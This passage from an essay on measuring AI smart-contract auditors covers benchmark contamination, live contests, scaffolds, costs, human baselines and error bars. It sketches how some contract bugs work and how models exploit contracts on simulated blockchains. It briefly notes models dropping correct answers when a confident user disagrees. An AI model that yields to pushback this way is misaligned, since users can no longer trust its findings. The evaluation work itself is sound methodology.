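Most of the change in rankings that Peng and colleagues emphasise comes from Gemini 3.1 Pro with custom tools, which fell from second place to last, and one setting of GPT-5.3-Codex. GLM-5 also rose from 25th to 7th, but 26 configurations took part in the EVMbench test and only eight in the incident test. Among those eight, GLM-5 moved from last place to second-last, and four others kept the same rank.

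Gemini's drop may be partly due to chance. It detected 6 of 20 incidents, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 15% to 52%, and its EVMbench score falls within that interval. Memorisation could also explain the drop, but so could the incidents containing fewer of the kinds of bug that Gemini is good at finding.

#### Why the higher scores don't settle the question

Seven of the eight configurations had a higher detection rate on the new incidents than on EVMbench. This does not rule out memorisation, because the two tests differ in other ways. An EVMbench project has three known bugs on average, while an incident has one. OpenAI observes that AI agents sometimes stop after finding a single issue. An AI auditor that found one known bug in every project and then stopped would score 40 / 120, or 33%, on EVMbench and 100% on the incidents.

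Comparing the incidents with the third column reverses the result. Seven of the eight configurations found a bug in a larger share of EVMbench projects than of incidents. This comparison is unfair in the other direction, because an AI auditor usually has several chances to find a bug in an EVMbench project.

Attackers had already exploited every bug in the incident set, while many contest findings never led to an attack, so the incident bugs may be easier to find than the average contest finding. All or nearly all configurations detected six of the 22, mostly plain errors within one function. None of the eight configurations detected four others, and another five were each detected by only one. These harder bugs typically involved several contracts or assumptions about a particular outside service.

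The change in a model's score therefore combines two effects:

change in score = effect of easier or harder bugs − loss of memorised answers

Evaluators cannot separate the effect of memorisation from that of bug difficulty using one model's results. They could add an older model whose training ended before the contest bugs and the incidents became public. The change in its score between the two sets would reflect only the difference in difficulty. Suppose the older model detects 15% of the contest bugs and 30% of the incidents, a gain of 15 points, while a newer model detects 50% and 55%, a gain of 5. Memorisation would then account for roughly 10 points of the newer model's contest score, assuming that easier bugs help both models equally. EVMbench's contests begin in July 2023, and a model from before then would be too weak for a useful comparison. It would be better to use only contests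 from 2025 and a model whose training ended in 2024.

#### The failed exploits

Peng and colleagues also asked five configurations to exploit the incidents. None of the 110 attempts produced a profitable attack, whereas the best configuration earned 61% of the available points in EVMbench's exploit mode. Other evidence suggests that the test conditions explain this gap, although a model that had relied on memorised answers might also fail on new code.

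Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a research project with Anthropic, had models attack contracts on simulated copies of real blockchains. Claude Opus 4.5, which is older than the strongest models in Peng and colleagues' test, succeeded on 13 of 20 contracts that attackers had exploited after its training cutoff. It had up to eight attempts per contract, a million units of the blockchain's currency to start with and a tool for finding trading routes. In Peng and colleagues' test, the AI agents had to obtain the tokens for the attack themselves. Their complete failure was probably due to these differences at least as much as to the newness of the bugs.

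### Splitting a benchmark at the training cutoff

Xiao and colleagues built the SCONE-bench test from 405 contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. To control for contamination, they reported separate results for attacks after each model's training cutoff, which was 1 June 2025 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 1 March 2025 for the others. Ten models together exploited 207 of the 405 contracts, or 51%. Three of the models together exploited 19 of the about 34 contracts attacked after the cutoffs, or 56%.

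The absence of a drop is mildly reassuring, but the task was to write attacks, not detect bugs, and the more recent attacks may have been easier to reproduce. The split also uses the date of the attack, which can be long after the flaw was first described. Developers often copy contracts from other projects, so an attack in July 2025 can exploit a mistake that was already well known in 2023. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that some risk of contamination remains.

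CyberChainBench provides stronger evidence that contamination affects detection. Huang and colleagues assembled 541 attacks from 2020 to 2026, drawing on the same public collection as SCONE-bench. To score in the detection task, an AI auditor must name the vulnerable function and choose the correct bug type from a list of five. The researchers compared 455 attacks from before 2025 with 86 from 2025 or later.

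| Model and task | Attacks before 2025 | Attacks from 2025 on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, detection | 36.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, detection | 39.1% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, exploitation | 44.9% | 38.8% |

For Claude Opus 4.7, the fall in detection has a 95% range of about 6 to 25 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Across the models, detection fell by 12 to 16 points, while exploitation and patching fell by only 2 to 6. Huang and colleagues argue that the models had read descriptions of the older bugs, which helps more with naming a bug than with writing new code to exploit or repair it. Task design is another likely reason, because the exploit task always tells the AI agent the type of bug and the vulnerable function, so it gains little from remembering them.

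Huang and colleagues say that all 86 later attacks happened after the training cutoffs of every model they tested. This conflicts with the cutoffs OpenZeppelin gives for two of the models, Claude Opus 4.6 (May 2025) and GPT-5.2 (August 2025). By those dates, the later group includes attacks that could be in the two models' training data. If memorisation caused the fall, its true effect on these models would be larger than the split indicates.

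The later contracts could also be harder. Evaluators could test this by plotting monthly detection rates for models with different cutoffs. Memorisation should make each model's detection rate drop around its own cutoff, while harder bugs should lower every model's rate in the same months. Huang and colleagues rated each attack as easy, medium or hard, so they could compare older and newer attacks of the same difficulty.

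A dataset with a recent start date can still include code that a model has seen. Security Boulevard's *Purpose-Built AI Security Agent Detected 92% of DeFi Contracts Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports a test by Cecuro, a company that sells an AI auditor, on 90 attacks between October 2024 and early 2026. The training data of a model with a May 2025 cutoff could include reports of attacks from roughly the first half of that period. Peng and colleagues use only incidents that happened after every tested model's release, which is safer because developers must collect training data before they release a model. But this rule leaves few cases, and they soon go out of date. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came out after the 22 incidents, so they may have been trained on the code involved.

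### Rewritten and unpublished code

Evaluators can rewrite old contest code and still use the judged findings. They can remove the project's name and comments, rename the contracts, functions and variables, and change the order of the functions. The code must still compile, and the original exploits must still work. If a model recognised the project mainly by its names, its recall should fall on the rewritten code.

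Recall could also fall because the new names are less informative. Renaming `withdraw` to `function17`, for example, removes a clue about where money leaves the contract. Evaluators should therefore choose natural replacement names and rewrite some unseen projects in the same way. If recall falls by 12 points on old projects and 4 on unseen ones, recognition accounts for about 8 points of the drop on old projects. The real effect could be larger, because a model may still recognise the structure of the code.

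Testing on private audits avoids public reports as long as the audits stay private. Dedaub, whose study Mansouri describes, has a section for audit reports on its website. Hiding a published report during the test would not remove it from a model's training data. The typical AI auditor's recall on Dedaub's Solidity projects almost doubled between June and autumn 2026. Better models probably explain most of the rise, but if any of the eight reports were public, the newer models could also have been more likely to have them in their training data.

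*Shuttle* used 23 projects from 2026 contests and confidential audits. It withheld the project names, which protects clients but prevents other researchers from repeating the test. Evaluators who use confidential code should make sure the model provider doesn't keep it for training.

Searching code with no known bugs avoids the problem of published answers. In October 2025, Xiao and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recently deployed contracts. Both models found two new exploitable bugs, with a combined simulated value of $3,694. One was in a function that was meant only to calculate rewards but credited tokens to anyone who called it. The other let anyone claim trading fees when a token's creator had not named a recipient. Four days after the second bug was found, an attacker independently used it to take about $1,000. These finds are good evidence that the models can detect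 bugs without having read the answers, but they don't provide a detection rate, because nobody knows how many other bugs the contracts contain.

### Entering contests before the results exist

An AI auditor that enters a live contest cannot have read its report. The table lists entries from 2025 and 2026 with judged results.

| AI auditor | Contest | Judged result |
|---|---|---|
| V12 | Cantina contest, 2025 | Found one of the two high-severity bugs |
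| *SPECA* | Ethereum's Fusaka upgrade, 2025 | 17 of 54 submissions valid, none high or medium |
| Heimdallr | One completed contest, reported in January 2026 | Its only submission accepted |
| *Shuttle* workflow | Unnamed contest, November 2026 | 78 of 84 submissions valid, third of 896 researchers |

The *Shuttle* workflow has by far the best result, but outsiders cannot check it against a leaderboard because the contest is unnamed. The live entry added steps to remove out-of-scope reports, merge duplicates and verify proofs of concept. Third place earned only $1,136 of the $50,000 pool, which suggests many other participants reported the same bugs. One of its high-severity findings was rarer, reported by only 13 participants. The bug let a trader repeatedly trigger an automatic adjustment within one transaction and drain 14% to 34% of the value of a lending-backed position.

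The workflow detected 47% of the high and medium findings in the live contest, compared with an average of 70% on the thirteen projects outside its development set. Memorisation could have raised the 70% average, since some of those projects came from public contests. However, recall ranged from 0% to 100% across the thirteen projects and was 38% and 49% on two of the larger ones, so 47% on one new project is unsurprising even without memorisation.

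#### Reruns after the results are public

Developers sometimes describe a rerun of a finished contest as if they had competed in it. *Winning a 2025 security contest in <20 minutes*, by 0xfirefist, introduces a new version of an AI auditor with a rerun of a contest on DODO's cross-chain exchange. About 100 researchers had found five high-severity and twelve medium-severity bugs in the original eight-day contest. The developers made more than 150 runs with different designs before settling on the new version. If any of those runs used the DODO code, the developers could have chosen the version that happened to do best on it, an advantage the human participants did not have.

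*SPECA* is a clearer case because it has both a live entry and a rerun. Its developers studied the seven serious bugs that the live version had missed, revised the system and ran it again on six of the eleven client programs. The new version detected 3 of 11 findings of low severity or above, including two of the three high-severity ones. *SPECA* reports that this would have beaten 49 of 51 human auditors. But the developers had used the missed bugs to guide their revisions, an advantage the human auditors didn't have. The rerun can check whether the revisions fixed known weaknesses, but a new live contest would be the right way to test whether they help elsewhere.

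Sherlock's *Web3 Audit Benchmark* is more open about the risk. It compares the company's own AI auditor with ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a contest from September 2024, and warns that the code may well appear in general-purpose models' training data. Such contamination may still skew a comparison of AI auditors on the same test, because their models may have been trained on different material.

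#### Cecuro's 93 rejected findings

Cecuro's press release *Five AI Agents Unanimously Confirmed a Security Vulnerability* (9 March 2026) claims a much worse result on unseen code. It says that Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, without special prompts or tools, produced 93 findings in three live contests on Sherlock and Code4rena, none of them valid. The same model had detected 47.5% of EVMbench's bugs in Peng and colleagues' test, so the contrast would be large if the claim held up.

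Cecuro sells a competing AI auditor, and its own team validated the findings. The release does not name the contests, date the validation, report any submissions to the contest judges or compare the findings with final results. If the contests were still running, as "live" implies, no official list of accepted bugs existed yet to check the findings against.

In one of the company's examples, five AI agents had confirmed a supposed error in a lending limit, but the model withdrew the claim after a person presented one arithmetic counterargument. Models sometimes abandon a correct answer when a confident user disagrees, so the withdrawal alone is weak evidence that the claim was wrong. A stronger example is a finding that assumed some changes survive when a transaction reverts, which is impossible on Ethereum.

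The release attributes the failure to the lack of feedback when an AI auditor has to find a bug by reading code. In exploit tests, the auditor can try an attack and see whether money moves. Lack of feedback can't be the whole explanation, because EVMbench's detection score doesn't depend on a successful attack either.

If the rejections are correct, they are strong evidence of low precision on those three projects. An AI auditor with a true precision of 10% would have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of filing 93 independent reports with none valid. But reports on the same code are not independent, and three contests are a small sample. Cecuro published its data online, so outside reviewers could compare the 93 findings with the contests' final results.

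#### Recording live results in advance

Live results are also open to selective reporting, because a team can enter ten contests and publicise only its best result. Evaluators can prevent this by announcing the contests beforehand and reporting every outcome. Instead of submitting every report to the judges, they can publish a cryptographic hash of the AI auditor's complete output during the contest. The hash is a short code that would change if anyone edited the file. After the platform publishes its findings, the evaluators release the output and score it. Anyone can then recompute the hash to confirm that the reports predate the published findings.

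## Differences in model, tools, budget and human baseline

Even on code that no model has seen, a detection rate depends on the rest of the auditing system and the test conditions as well as the model. In *Shuttle*, four AI auditors used the same model, Luna, on the same 13 projects, and their average recall on bugs of medium severity or above ranged from 8.3% to 70.3%.

| AI auditor | With Luna | With Terra | With Claude Sonnet |
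|---|---|---|---|
| Codex Security | 8.3% | 31.9% | not tested |
| Pashov | 24.4% | 42.7% | 44.3% |
| *Shuttle*'s first workflow | 28.6% | not tested | not tested |
| *Shuttle*'s final workflow | 70.3% | not tested | not tested |

*Shuttle* ran the two rival tools only once, on their default settings, so they might have come closer with better tuning. The comparison between its own first and last workflows is fairer, because both used the same model, and recall more than doubled. A few tiny projects don't explain the gain, since recall still rises from about 22% to 70% when all 114 bugs are counted equally.

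The first workflow divided the code into modules, listed possible threats, and reasoned about them. The final one splits these three steps into many smaller ones. One of the paper's examples shows why this can help. A vault holds 100 tokens, and its users own 10 shares. Withdrawing one token should cost a tenth of a share, but the contract rounds this down to zero, so an attacker can withdraw 90 tokens, one at a time, for nothing. To find this bug, an AI auditor has to read the deposit and withdrawal functions together, suspect the conversion formula, pass that formula on to the next step, and check what happens when it returns zero. If the auditor summarises its suspicion as "precision loss" in one step, it may dismiss the bug as harmless in the next.

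### The 26 configurations of March 2026

EVMbench tested 14 configurations and reported a best detection score of 45.6%. It usually ran each model on its own developer's scaffold, so readers can't separate the model's effect on the score from the scaffold's. Peng and colleagues expanded the test to 26 configurations on three scaffolds: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and the open-source OpenCode. Ten of the configurations used models from Anthropic, Google and Z.ai.

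| Model | Developer's scaffold | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57 bugs (47.5%) | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 (30.8%) | 43 (35.8%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35 (29.2%) | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32 (26.7%) | 35 (29.2%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with custom tools | not tested | 45 (37.5%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | not tested | 42 (35.0%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not tested | 20 (16.7%) |
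| GLM-5 | not tested | 25 (20.8%) |

The other 16 used OpenAI's models at four levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much text the model may generate before it answers.

| Model and scaffold | Low | Medium | High | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, Codex CLI | 24.2% | 25.8% | 28.3% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, Codex CLI | 27.5% | 21.7% | 22.5% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, Codex CLI with several agents | 23.3% | 22.5% | 21.7% | 25.8% |
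| GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenCode | 29.2% | 24.2% | 27.5% | 23.3% |

Six pairs of configurations differ only in whether they use OpenCode or the model developer's scaffold. Two pairs use Claude models and four use GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenCode's detection rate was 1.7 to 5 percentage points higher in five pairs and 1.7 points lower in the sixth. Across all six pairs, OpenCode found 203 bugs and the developers' scaffolds found 185, an average lead of 2.5 points.

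This is weak evidence that OpenCode is better. Peng and colleagues ran most configurations only once, and four of the six differences are only two or three bugs. *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* reports three runs of one EVMbench configuration, which found 79, 79 and 78 bugs, and three runs of another, which found 97, 95 and 100. Chance can therefore change a score by several bugs. If the scaffolds were equally good, one of them would still win at least five of six comparisons about 22% of the time.

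Timeouts add to the uncertainty because some configurations completed only 35 to 39 of the 40 tasks, but Peng and colleagues still divided their scores by 120, or three bugs for each of the 40 tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 found 43 bugs in 35 completed tasks on OpenCode and 37 in 38 on Claude Code. Its recall on completed tasks was therefore about 41% on OpenCode and 32% on Claude Code, which widens the gap from 5 points to more than 8. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same adjustment shrinks OpenCode's lead from 2.5 points to about 1. Neither calculation is clearly right, because a timeout is a real failure for the user, but a longer time limit might have prevented it.

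The ranking is less precise than it looks, because the configurations in 6th and 21st place are only eight bugs apart. Claude Opus 4.6's 12-bug lead is harder to attribute to chance, but the runner-up used a different scaffold.

More reasoning effort helped GPT-5.2 slightly and often hurt GPT-5.3-Codex, which did best at low effort in two of its three setups. In exploit mode, GPT-5.2 earned 37.5% of the points at low effort and 29.2% at the highest. Peng and colleagues suggest that the model may overthink simple attacks, but exploit mode has only 24 points, so the scores differ by only two points. Effort made a much larger difference in the PROBE test on ordinary software, where GPT-5.6 Luna's recall more than tripled between the lowest and highest settings. EVMbench's single runs show only that the highest setting may not be best. Evaluators should choose the setting before the test or use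 separate projects to select it.

### Scores since March

By the end of May, the best score in this comparison was out of date. *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* tested newer models on the same 120 bugs. It also gave them 83 skills, which are folders of instructions that an AI agent can open when needed. The skills contained checklists, audit procedures and advice on using conventional security scanners.

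| Model and scaffold | Without skills | With skills | Audits in which it opened a skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 65.8% | 80.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 51.7% | 53.3% | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, Antigravity | 39.2% | 41.7% | 13 |
| GLM-5.1, OpenCode | 30.0% | 34.2% | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Codex | 28.3% | 26.7% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, OpenCode | 28.3% | 25.8% | 1 |
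| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Claude Code | 26.7% | 24.2% | 0 |

In March, the best result for an OpenAI model on OpenAI's own scaffold was 28.3%, which GPT-5.5 more than doubled. GPT-5.5's score without skills nearly equals the 67% that Nethermind reported in April for its specialised AI auditor. Memorisation may have helped, since most of the contest reports were public long before GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, but it may have helped the older models too.

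Without skills, DeepSeek-V4-Pro found 32 to 34 bugs on each of the three scaffolds (Codex, OpenCode and Claude Code), and the paper concludes that the model matters more than the scaffold. This doesn't contradict the *Shuttle* result. All three scaffolds are general coding tools that let a model read files and run commands but leave it to plan the audit itself, whereas *Shuttle*'s workflow prescribes the steps. Prescribing the steps can change the results a great deal even though replacing one general tool with another probably changes little.

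The skills helped GPT-5.5 considerably, and the gain appeared in all three repeated runs. But twelve of the 83 skills contain case studies or past incidents, so GPT-5.5 may have read about some of the bugs in the test. For most of the other models, the differences are probably noise. Claude Opus 4.8 found two more bugs when skills were available, though it never opened a skill. DeepSeek-V4-Pro didn't open any on Codex or Claude Code either, and found two fewer bugs on Codex and three fewer on Claude Code.

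Dedaub's two rounds, which Mansouri describes, show a similar pace of change on private audits. The median setup found 23% of the 22 serious Solidity bugs in June (about five) and 45% in the autumn (about ten). Mansouri attributes most of the progress to the models themselves.

Mansouri also writes that the gap between plain models and specialised AI auditors is closing. In June the best specialised auditor found 40% of the bugs, against 23% for a plain model. In the autumn the figures were 60% and 45%. The specialised auditor's relative lead shrank from about 1.7 times as many bugs to 1.3 times, but the absolute gap only fell from 17 points to 15, a change of less than half a bug.

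### What a higher detection rate costs

Dedaub's costs per 10,000 lines are about $756 for the heaviest pipeline and $13 to $22 for a single prompt. At those rates, the 3,000 lines of a typical $60,000 contest would cost about $227 with the pipeline and $4 to $7 with the prompt, both tiny fractions of the prize pool. Suppose a 10,000-line project has 20 serious bugs, and the pipeline finds 60% of them while the prompt finds 45%. The pipeline would then find three more bugs, at an extra cost of about $250 each. Few sponsors would refuse that price, though the pipeline's autumn result is based on only four of the six Solidity audits.

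A fair test would also give the pipeline and the single prompt the same budget. One pipeline run costs as much as 34 to 58 runs of the single prompt, which together would find more than a single run does. Dedaub ran each AI auditor only once, so its results can't show whether the pipeline would still be ahead with equal budgets.

Systems that cost more to run don't reliably have higher recall. *Shuttle*'s final workflow cost an average of $4.92 per project, and between $0.97 and $11.71 on individual projects in the group of 13. A rival system, KnowDit, reached its $400 limit on one of the same projects after finding one of the eight known bugs. On the five projects both systems audited, *Shuttle*'s workflow found 61.9% of the bugs of all severities and KnowDit found 24.9%. GPT-5.5 cost about 5% less to run on EVMbench when it used skills, even though it found 18 more bugs.

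These figures cover only the fees for running the models. *Shuttle*'s $4.92 excludes the cost of developing the workflow over eight rounds and the filtering and proof-of-concept work that a contest entry needs. Model prices change quickly, so evaluators should record the number of tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) as well as the dollar cost.

A limit in the prompt can matter as much as the budget. In February 2026, Sherlock compared its own AI auditor with ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the code from the Flayer contest. An outside researcher judged every report.

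| AI auditor | Reports | Judged valid |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 8 | 4, including one duplicate and one informational remark |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16 | 1 |
| Sherlock AI v2.2 | 38 | 21 |

The prompt for ChatGPT and Claude asked for 8 to 20 findings. Sherlock's system ran its standard multi-step audit and filed 38, so neither general model could have matched its 21 valid reports while following the instructions. The limit explains at most part of the difference, since both models filed fewer than 20 findings and most of Claude's were invalid. But ChatGPT's precision was close to the Sherlock system's (50% and 55%), and a prompt asking for every bug might have produced a longer list of similar quality.

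### One run, the best run and the union

Evaluators who run an AI auditor several times can summarise the results in at least three ways. Suppose a project has ten known bugs, labelled A to J, and three runs find

- A, B, C and D
- A, B and E
- A, B, C, F and G

Recall averages 40% per run. It is 50% for the best run and 70% for the union of all runs, which counts a bug if any run found it.

A user who runs the auditor once should expect the average result across runs. The best run is a poor measure because only someone who already knows the answers can identify it. Users can get the union of findings from all runs, but they have to pay for every run and read all the findings.

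If every bug had the same chance r of detection in each run, and the runs were independent, then

union recall after k runs = 1 − (1 − r)^k

In practice, repeated runs gain less than the formula predicts. A single run of *Shuttle*'s final workflow found about 70% of the 114 bugs, and three runs together found 79% instead of the predicted 97%. A single run of the first workflow found about 22%, and three runs together found 37% instead of the predicted 53%. Some bugs are hard for the same system every time, so repeating a run mostly finds the easier ones again. Three runs of the first workflow found about half as many bugs as one run of the final workflow.

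Repeated runs can still differ when their totals are similar. The three runs of GPT-5.5 without skills found almost the same number of bugs, but those bugs were worth 50%, 64% and 56% of the contest rewards. The runs must therefore have found partly different bugs, and combining them would give more bugs than any single run.

Combining different models may find more issues than running one model repeatedly. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a test by the company Echo on three open-source projects that were not smart contracts. Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 used the same search procedure and produced 446 reports. After Echo removed repeats, false alarms, unreachable code and documented behaviour, 121 potential issues remained. Of these, 100 were found by one model alone, 20 by two models and one by all three. On average, each model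 found about 48 issues, or 39% of the 121. Echo calls the issues only "potential", so some may be mistakes. Models are less likely to agree on a mistake than on a real bug, so the overlap on real bugs could be larger.

All of Dedaub's AI auditors together found 73% in the autumn, but the best one found 60%, so no user of a single system would get the combined rate. The combined rate also cannot fall as evaluators add systems, so it means little unless the number of systems and runs is also reported.

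The time people spend reading reports also adds up. The table gives an invented example with 20 known bugs, in which each system files 30 reports. Evaluators merge duplicate reports, and a person takes ten minutes to check each remaining report.

| Systems combined | Known bugs found | Reports to read | Total review time | Review time per additional bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 (45%) | 30 | 5 hours | 33 minutes |
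| 2 | 12 (60%) | 54 | 9 hours | 80 minutes |
| 3 | 14 (70%) | 75 | 12.5 hours | 105 minutes |
| 4 | 15 (75%) | 94 | 15.7 hours | 190 minutes |

The fourth system adds 19 reports and only one known bug. Finding that bug may justify three more hours of review if it could empty the contract. But the share of reports that match a known bug has fallen from 30% to 16%, and tired reviewers may start to reject valid reports. The union's recall of 75% is therefore not directly comparable with one system's 45%.

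### How much one participant finds

A contest's ground truth consists of what its participants found, so their combined recall is 100% by construction. An AI auditor with 47% recall does worse than all the participants combined, but few individual participants come close to 47%.

*Shuttle*'s workflow found 47% of the high and medium bugs in its live contest, and only one of the 896 participants found more. Nobody found more than six of the eight high-severity bugs. In the much smaller Numoen contest, the participant who earned about half the prize pool found three of the seven high and medium bugs, or 43%. For Ethereum's Fusaka upgrade, *SPECA* calculated that finding 3 of 11 bugs would have been enough to beat 49 of the 51 human auditors.

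Even a strong participant's unique contribution is modest. Consensys Diligence counted the bugs that each of the ten highest-ranked participants in its Code4rena data had reported alone. With high-severity bugs worth 9 points and medium ones worth 3, these bugs made up an average of 8.9% of a contest's total value (95% interval 7.1% to 10.8%). The calculation excludes contests where the participant had no recorded finding, so the average over all the contests they entered is probably lower.

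Ordinary developers find far fewer vulnerabilities. In *Defying the Odds* (2024), 35 participants reviewed contracts for the Solana blockchain that contained known vulnerabilities. Seven (20%) found at least one, two found at least three, and nobody found them all. They had less to gain than contest participants and were not necessarily auditors, so these results are a baseline for a project reviewing its own code rather than for experts.

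Evaluators can calculate the average participant's recall from the published results of any contest that lists who reported each bug:

average recall = total number of reports, counting each participant once per bug / (number of participants × number of bugs)

If 40 participants made 69 such reports about ten bugs, the average recall is 69 / 400, or 17%. This average depends heavily on who counts as a participant. In the contest that advertised 573 participants but had 58 with a valid finding, counting all 573 would cut the average to about a tenth.

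### Fairer human baselines

A small team is a better comparison for a conventional audit, which usually involves two or three people. Evaluators can estimate what such a team would have found by drawing k participants at random from the P who took part. If r of the P reported a particular bug, the chance that the team includes at least one of them is

1 − C(P − r, k) / C(P, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. Averaging this over all the bugs gives the team's expected recall. Suppose that in the contest with 40 participants, 20 people reported each of two easy bugs, eight reported each of three others, and the remaining five bugs had one reporter each.

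| Baseline | Expected recall |
|---|---|
| One participant | 17% |
| Team of three | 36% |
| Team of ten | 60% |
| All 40 participants | 100% |

An AI auditor with a recall of 40% would beat the average participant and the typical team of three, but not the team of ten. An audit firm would choose a stronger team than one drawn at random, so evaluators could also draw only from participants with a strong record in earlier contests. They shouldn't choose the team using results from the contest itself, because that would select people who happened to do well on this code.

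The ground truth also favours the people who created it. A valid bug found by only one participant joins the list and raises that participant's score, but an AI auditor tested later gets no credit for finding a bug that every participant missed. Evaluators can correct for this by scoring each participant only on bugs that somebody else also found. A participant who found four of ten bugs, one of them alone, would then score 3 / 9, or 33%, instead of 40%. That score can be fairly compared with the AI auditor's recall on the same nine bugs.

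In Dedaub's study, human and AI auditors found 77 serious bugs between them. The human auditors found 79% of these, and the AI auditors together found 62%. The people worked in teams, and the 62% combines the findings of many AI systems, so neither figure is the detection rate of a single person or system.

Giving both sides equal time is harder. Runtime Verification notes that contest participants report their own hours, which makes the figures unreliable. The firm also suggests that participants may neglect code that seems unlikely to contain a unique, severe bug. So a person's low recall across the whole codebase can reflect a choice about where to search. Evaluators who want an equal-time baseline would have to pay auditors to review all the code for a fixed number of hours.

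An equal-money baseline has to include the cost of checking the AI auditor's reports, because a contest's prize pool pays for the participants' searching and usually for the judging too. *Shuttle*'s workflow cost about $5 per project to run, far less than a $50,000 prize pool. But if an AI auditor filed 100 reports, checking them at ten minutes each and $150 an hour would cost $2,500.

Contest rank avoids some of these problems because everyone had the same code and deadline, but it doesn't measure plain recall. Code4rena designed its scoring to reward unique findings and encourage people to form teams, so one name on its leaderboard could represent several people. *Shuttle*'s workflow came second by the number of high- and medium-severity bugs found and third in the final ranking.

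Whether AI or people perform better can also depend on the human team and the measure chosen. Pogorelec (2026), in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, reports that teams using AI were faster in tests on Hack The Box, a platform for hacking exercises, but the best human team solved more challenges than the best AI-assisted team.

Recent contest results no longer provide a baseline for people working without AI. CodeHawks tells participants that AI tools greatly help in finding bugs, although it disqualifies those whose submissions are mainly AI-written. Nobody knows how much of a recent contest's ground truth participants found with such tools. An AI auditor's rank in a 2026 contest therefore compares the auditor with people who may be using similar models. Contests from 2021 and 2022 are better evidence of what people can do unaided, but models are also more likely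 to have been trained on their reports.

Dedaub's eight audits predate the firm's use of AI, so they compare AI auditors with people. But as Mansouri points out, they can't show what people and AI achieve together. To measure that, evaluators could randomly assign auditors of similar experience to work with or without the AI auditor, on the same code and for the same number of hours.

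## Reporting rates so that studies can be compared

Published detection rates on EVMbench range from below 20% to above 90%. They differ partly because some AI auditors are better than others, but also because of chance, how evaluators count detections, and test conditions that readers often can't see. To separate these causes, readers need to know how each study calculated its rate, how uncertain the rate is, and which bugs each system found.

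### Pooling bugs or averaging projects

An evaluator with results from several projects can calculate recall in two ways:

- pooled recall = bugs found in all projects / bugs in all projects
- per-project recall = sum of the recall on each project / number of projects

If an AI auditor finds the only bug in one project and two of the nine bugs in another, its pooled recall is 3 / 10, or 30%. Its average per-project recall is (100% + 22%) / 2, or 61%.

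Pooled recall is the share of all bugs in the set that the auditor found. Per-project recall is that share calculated for each project and then averaged, which is closer to what a developer with one project wants to know. But a project with a single bug can only score 0% or 100%, so a few small projects can move the average a lot.

Pooling detection rates makes sense only when the tests are of the same kind. Gattermayer and colleagues state that their AI auditor, Wake Arena, discovered 51.4% of all reported findings, which matches 89 of 173 findings across two very different tests. Wake Arena found 63 of the 94 high-severity bugs in the Zellic set (67%) and 26 of 79 findings of all severities in three client audits (33%). The combined rate does not represent performance on either test, and it would have been lower if the firm had included more client audits with similar results.

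### How uncertain 57 out of 120 is

Claude Opus 4.6 found 57 of EVMbench's 120 bugs in the test by Peng and colleagues. The 120 bugs are a sample of all the serious bugs that an AI auditor might face, and another sample would have given a different score. If the bugs were independent, the standard error would be

√( r × (1 − r) / n ) = √( 0.475 × 0.525 / 120 ) = 4.6 percentage points

The 95% range is 1.96 standard errors either way, or about 39% to 56%.

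Bugs in the same repository are not independent, because an AI auditor that understands a project well will tend to find several of its bugs. With m bugs per repository and a correlation of ρ between them, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With three bugs per repository and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1.6. The 120 bugs then carry as much information as 75 independent ones, so the range widens to about 36–59%.

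Peng and colleagues' results suggest that 0.3 is a reasonable guess for the correlation. Claude Opus 4.6 found at least one bug in 30 of the 40 repositories. If every repository had three bugs and it had an independent 47.5% chance of finding each one, it should have found at least one in about 34. The beta-binomial, a standard statistical model, predicts 29.6 with a correlation of 0.3. The true correlation may be lower, because repositories have different numbers of bugs, which would also reduce the count. But these differences also widen the range, because a few repositories with many bugs have more influence on the score.

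The correction can be much larger on other tests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated standard errors for DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for questions that share a passage tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

### Resampling whole repositories

Evaluators don't have to guess the correlation if they have the results for each bug. They can estimate the range with a bootstrap, which imitates drawing new samples from the same source:

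1. Draw 40 repositories at random from the 40 in the benchmark, putting each one back after drawing it. Some will appear twice or more, and others not at all.
2. Include all the bugs of every repository drawn, and calculate recall.
3. Repeat this about 10,000 times.
4. Discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the results. The remaining results span the 95% range.

Drawing whole repositories keeps related bugs together, so the range reflects their correlation. Drawing single bugs would give a narrower range, roughly 39% to 56%. The same procedure works for per-project recall. With only a dozen or so projects, it tends to give ranges that are too narrow, so evaluators should treat the width of the range as a minimum.

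Mistakes of this sort seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. The paper itself resamples whole questions instead of individual rewordings of them.

### What repeated runs can and cannot reduce

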